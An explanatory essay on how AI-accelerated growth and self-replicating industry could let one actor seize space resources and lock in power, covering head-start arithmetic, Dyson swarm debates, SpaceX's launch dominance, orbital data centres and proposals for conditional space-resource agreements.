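MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the amount of research AI systems can do is growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Once AI systems can collectively match human researchers, total research effort would start to grow far faster than it ever has. Even allowing for slow experiments and increasingly difficult discoveries, they think the world would more likely than not make a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade.

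Some of that progress would go into robots. Today, a company that doubles its machines also needs more people to run them, so labour limits how fast industry can grow. If AI and dexterous robots could do nearly all the work, they could mine the ore, make the parts, and build power stations, factories and more robots. Industry would then grow about as fast as its factories and robots could build copies of themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could double every few years or even every few months, based on how quickly companies now build factories and robots. They expect growth to be slower at first because people would have to help build the first capable robots.

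Such an industry would eventually expand beyond Earth, which receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Asteroids and moons also hold large amounts of materials that are scarce here. Because the Outer Space Treaty doesn't settle who owns what a company extracts, these resources might in practice go to whoever arrives first. Each load of metal could be made into more robots and solar panels, which would bring in the next load sooner. The owner could become too powerful for other countries to challenge without attacking them or making them poorer.

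MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this with Russia, which expanded its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better military technology than its neighbours. The Russian state is still powerful, largely because of that land. The example shows that gains from territory can survive revolutions, but it is a favourable case, since Spain and Britain also used a technological lead to build enormous empires and lost most of them.

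The last step, from a large lead to lock-in, is the least certain. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials who might turn against them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that loyal AI systems could remove that check. Accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output, so an actor that controlled much of that output could try to claim other stars before anyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think settlers could defend a star system more easily than an attacker could take it, in which case the first division of the stars might last indefinitely.

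### How much a head start is worth

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not taken from MacAskill and Moorhouse, shows why the speed of growth matters so much. Suppose two actors start from the same size and double in size every *T* years, but one starts *L* years earlier. By the time the follower starts, the leader has doubled *L/T* times and is 2^(*L/T*) times as large. The leader's share of the total is 2^(*L/T*) / (1 + 2^(*L/T*)). With a lead of one year, the results are:

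| Doubling time | Leader's size compared with the follower's | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.07 times | 52% |
| 1 year | 2 times | 67% |
| 6 months | 4 times | 80% |
| 3 months | 16 times | 94% |

A one-year delay hardly matters in an economy that doubles every ten years, but in one that doubles every three months, it leaves the follower with 6% of the total.

The leader's share stays constant once both are growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a more worrying case, in which growth rates keep rising. The leader would then always grow faster than the follower because it is further along, so its share would keep rising.

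The calculation leaves out trade, force, law and physical bottlenecks. A follower might buy robots from the leader and skip several doublings. The follower might also attack while it still could, or the leader might attack first. Governments could limit how much anyone took. The leader could also run short of a vital material and stall while the follower caught up, unless the leader had already taken what the follower needed. A head start is therefore most likely to last if the leader can keep others away from the resources.

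### The race for the Sun's energy

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, applies similar reasoning to the solar system. One actor might first take control of Earth through AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody did, one might later take control of the Sun's energy or, failing that, the galaxy. The essay estimates a roughly 70% chance that the long-term future will be decided by competition on Earth, a 30% chance that it will be decided in the solar system, and almost no chance that it will be decided in the galaxy. These figures are the writer's own guesses.

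The contest for the solar system would be over a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar panels orbiting the Sun. The essay draws on a 2013 plan to build one out of the planet Mercury. The first panels would power the mining of material for more panels, so progress would be slow for decades and then extremely fast. In that plan, 99% of the material is mined in the last 4 of 31 years.

An actor who noticed the project late would have to spend heavily to catch up. A swarm's panel area would grow about 80-fold in its first four years of self-expansion, by the essay's estimate. If the leader had invested $500 million, a rival starting four years later would need about $40 billion to match it. At that growth rate, the area would double roughly every eight months, and an actor with a one-year lead would get about 75% of the total in the two-actor calculation.

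It is less clear how anyone would get several years ahead. The essay suggests that a builder could pose as an asteroid-mining company, because panels a few millimetres thick would be nearly invisible from Earth when edge-on. The writer is only about 20% confident that this could work, and even then not for long. One commenter doubts that the gap would arise, arguing that if a one-year delay were decisive, every country or company with the technology would know it and start at once.

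The writer replies that rivals might be fighting for survival on Earth or unwilling to spend so much on space, and that a mining company might already have most of the equipment in place. These are plausible ways to get a lead, but governments now track one another's rockets closely and would have strong reasons to watch a company rapidly expanding its mines. Another commenter compares the gap between present-day research and a self-replicating factory in deep space to the gap between a medieval blacksmith and a modern battery plant. Closing it quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide.

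The time needed to build a swarm is also very uncertain. The essay gives a range of 20 to 60 years for a complete swarm, but its writer calls this a subjective opinion in the comments, based partly on unfinished work. A commenter points out that a billion kilograms of equipment that doubled every month could take Mercury apart in about four years, ignoring problems such as waste heat. If building took decades, other countries would have time to respond.

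### Whether growth on Earth would decide the contest

A commenter whom the essay's writer calls Tom raises the more basic problem that Earth may have so much room for growth that one actor would gain a decisive strategic advantage before going to space.

Figures from MacAskill and Moorhouse give this some support. People produce energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so energy use could in principle double about thirteen times before it matched that sunlight. If it doubled every three months, this would take just over three years. An actor that had 94% of the world's industry by then would have little need for asteroid resources to dominate everyone else.

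But growth on Earth would probably slow well before that point. People already own most of the useful land, and governments can tax or block a company that wants to cover it with factories. Heat is another limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if fusion plants produced half as much power as Earth receives from the sun, the planet would warm by tens of degrees. Space has room for about thirty further doublings, and nobody lives there who could object.

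Tom's objection therefore seems strong if one actor is already far ahead when the industrial explosion begins. In that case, rules for space would come too late to matter much. They matter more if two or three powers remain roughly equal on Earth and one of them can break the tie by expanding into space. A November 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeWord* considers a version of this scenario, in which China pulls ahead in industry on Earth and the United States tries to make up for it with a lead in space.

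### Distance and physical limits

The solar system is also hard for one actor to control, because radiation damages electronics and sending power or data between planets is difficult. In the comments on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, its writer concedes that growth might depend on some scarce input, such as materials for onboard computers or argon for ion engines. If that input were an advanced chip that only factories on Earth could make, the countries with those factories would keep considerable bargaining power.

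An owner wouldn't have to direct every mine from Earth if AI systems could run them and stay loyal, so distance protects followers less than it might seem to. Some of the physics also favours a struggle for sole control, because a swarm of solar panels closer to the Sun would shade those farther out. Rivals might keep building closer to the Sun until their panels could no longer shed the heat.

Distance is a stronger objection to one actor ruling the galaxy. The essay's guess is that a star system with its own swarm could defend itself with about a fifth of the attacker's energy. Several powers that set out at about the same time could then all survive. But this defensive advantage would also protect a single power that arrived everywhere first, as MacAskill and Moorhouse fear.

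A leader could also try to stop its rivals from reaching space. In Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?*, Moorhouse examined one method, filling the space around Earth with debris. Rockets now have little shielding because collisions are so rare. More shielding would make them much harder to disable, and would add a large but manageable amount of weight. Moorhouse doesn't rule out better ways to block launches, and suspects that militaries already study them as a defence against missiles.

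The November podcast episode covered several ways for rivals to fight back, including jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. One guest, the former Forethought researcher Avi Parrack, expects the United States to build the ability to lock others out of space but not to use it. Much would then depend on whether China believed that the United States would hold back.

### Launch and computing in orbit

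Nobody has built a self-replicating industry in space, but access to space is already highly concentrated. SpaceX carries nearly 80% of all payload sent into space and conducts 94% of American launches, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026). The space blog Behind the Black counts 168 SpaceX launches in 2025, more than the rest of the world combined.

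Starship, the large rocket SpaceX is developing, could increase this concentration. Only SpaceX and Blue Origin are investing significant private money in rockets of this class, according to The Aerospace Corporation (2026). Parrack and his fellow guest Tom Davidson discussed why Starship could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity.

Launch costs depend heavily on how often SpaceX can reuse each rocket. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) estimates that Starship could cut them from about $1,500 per kilogram to about $93 if both stages flew ten times, and $51 if they flew twenty-five times. By early 2026 SpaceX had flown Starship eleven times and reused one booster, but it had not yet caught or reused the upper stage.

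Cheap launches might make it worthwhile to run AI in orbit. Solar panels in a suitable orbit get nearly constant sunlight and produce three to five times as much energy as they would at a good site on the ground. Google has announced a project to put its AI chips on satellites, and SpaceX has applied to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation already has twelve satellites in operation.

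Parrack and Moorhouse estimate the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years. In orbit, it would cost $48.2 billion if launches cost $250 per kilogram, or $35 billion at $100 per kilogram with somewhat lighter servers. The same capacity on Earth costs between $36.8 billion and $42.5 billion. Their figures account for broken chips that nobody could replace, which might reduce an orbital data centre's computing power by 38% over five years. Slow links between satellites would make it hard to train the largest models in orbit, though answering users' requests should be easier.

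Leaving transformative AI aside, they think orbital data centres probably won't provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030 but could provide much of the new capacity built during the 2030s. One reader of Forethought's related podcast page, *Will we put data centers in space*, thinks this is far too optimistic and puts the chance of launches costing $100 per kilogram by 2032 below 5%.

SpaceX now also owns an AI developer, xAI, and went public in June 2026. *Beyond the Blue* (Lisikh, 2026) reports that the company has yet to turn a profit. Elon Musk's companies already cover rockets, satellites, AI and a social network, a combination that UnHerd's *Elon Musk's plan to save humanity* (2026) calls "a vertical stack of power unlike any wielded in human history". The practical concern is that rival AI developers might have to buy launches from SpaceX. Parrack and Moorhouse add that SpaceX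 could afford early losses on orbital data centres if those losses secured the market before other cheap rockets became available.

All of this is an ordinary commercial first-mover advantage. Orbital data centres don't mine asteroids or build more data centres, and all their parts come from factories on Earth. SpaceX also needs launch and radio licences from the American government, whose current approvals for Starship's launch sites allow only 145 launches a year. SpaceX's lead would matter much more if self-expanding industry began while the company still controlled most cheap launches. After that, launch capacity would become less important, because new machines would no longer have to come from Earth.

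### Agreements with a trigger

MacAskill lists possible remedies in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. States could ban the use of certain kinds or quantities of space resources, or require approval from many countries before anyone claims them. They could also agree on restrictions that take effect only under certain conditions, for example once an intelligence explosion begins or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

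A conditional agreement requires very little of anyone today. A government that thinks rapid expansion is science fiction gives up almost nothing by signing, and one that takes it seriously gets some protection in case a rival ends up leading. In the meantime, companies could keep launching satellites and testing mining equipment.

The size of the trigger needs to be chosen carefully. If Earth's economy stood still and the space economy doubled every year, the space economy would take between six and seven years to grow from 1% of the size of Earth's to the same size. If it doubled every three months, it would take about twenty months. Negotiators would have to settle the shares, inspections and penalties before the trigger was reached, because they would have little time afterwards.

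How the space economy is defined also matters. Broad estimates that include satellite television and navigation services already put it at around half a percent of world output, so ordinary business on Earth could trigger the agreement. A measure of the energy or material that industry uses beyond Earth orbit would work better. It would also cover resources, which the ownership rules in the 2023 paper by Zilgalvis and his co-authors do not.

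MacAskill also recommends temporary rules, which lapse unless governments renew them. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began with interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Restrictions on space resources could lapse just as one actor was pulling ahead, so they might need to stay in force until the parties agreed on a replacement.

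Another proposal is to include a clause in new space laws that requires international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. MacAskill thinks this could be done without much resistance. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* focuses on nearer activities, such as asteroid mining and solar power in space, because the rules for a Dyson swarm would probably develop from the rules for those activities.

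Enforcement is the main weakness of all these proposals, because a restriction would take effect just when the leader had most to gain from ignoring it. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that if international law clearly prohibited an exclusive grab for resources, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. That is a reason to set a low threshold for triggering the restriction. Inspectors could count large mines and factories, which are easier to see than software.

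Governments have shown little sign of interest so far. MacAskill thinks space law negotiators regard very rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years as too unlikely to discuss, and American policy is permissive towards private mining. The United States also has the least reason to accept limits while it controls most of the world's launch capacity. China has more reason to want them, and might offer something in return, such as limits on its own industrial growth. Parrack and Davidson discussed how the American lead in space could shape a wider bargain between the two countries even if a space race never happened.
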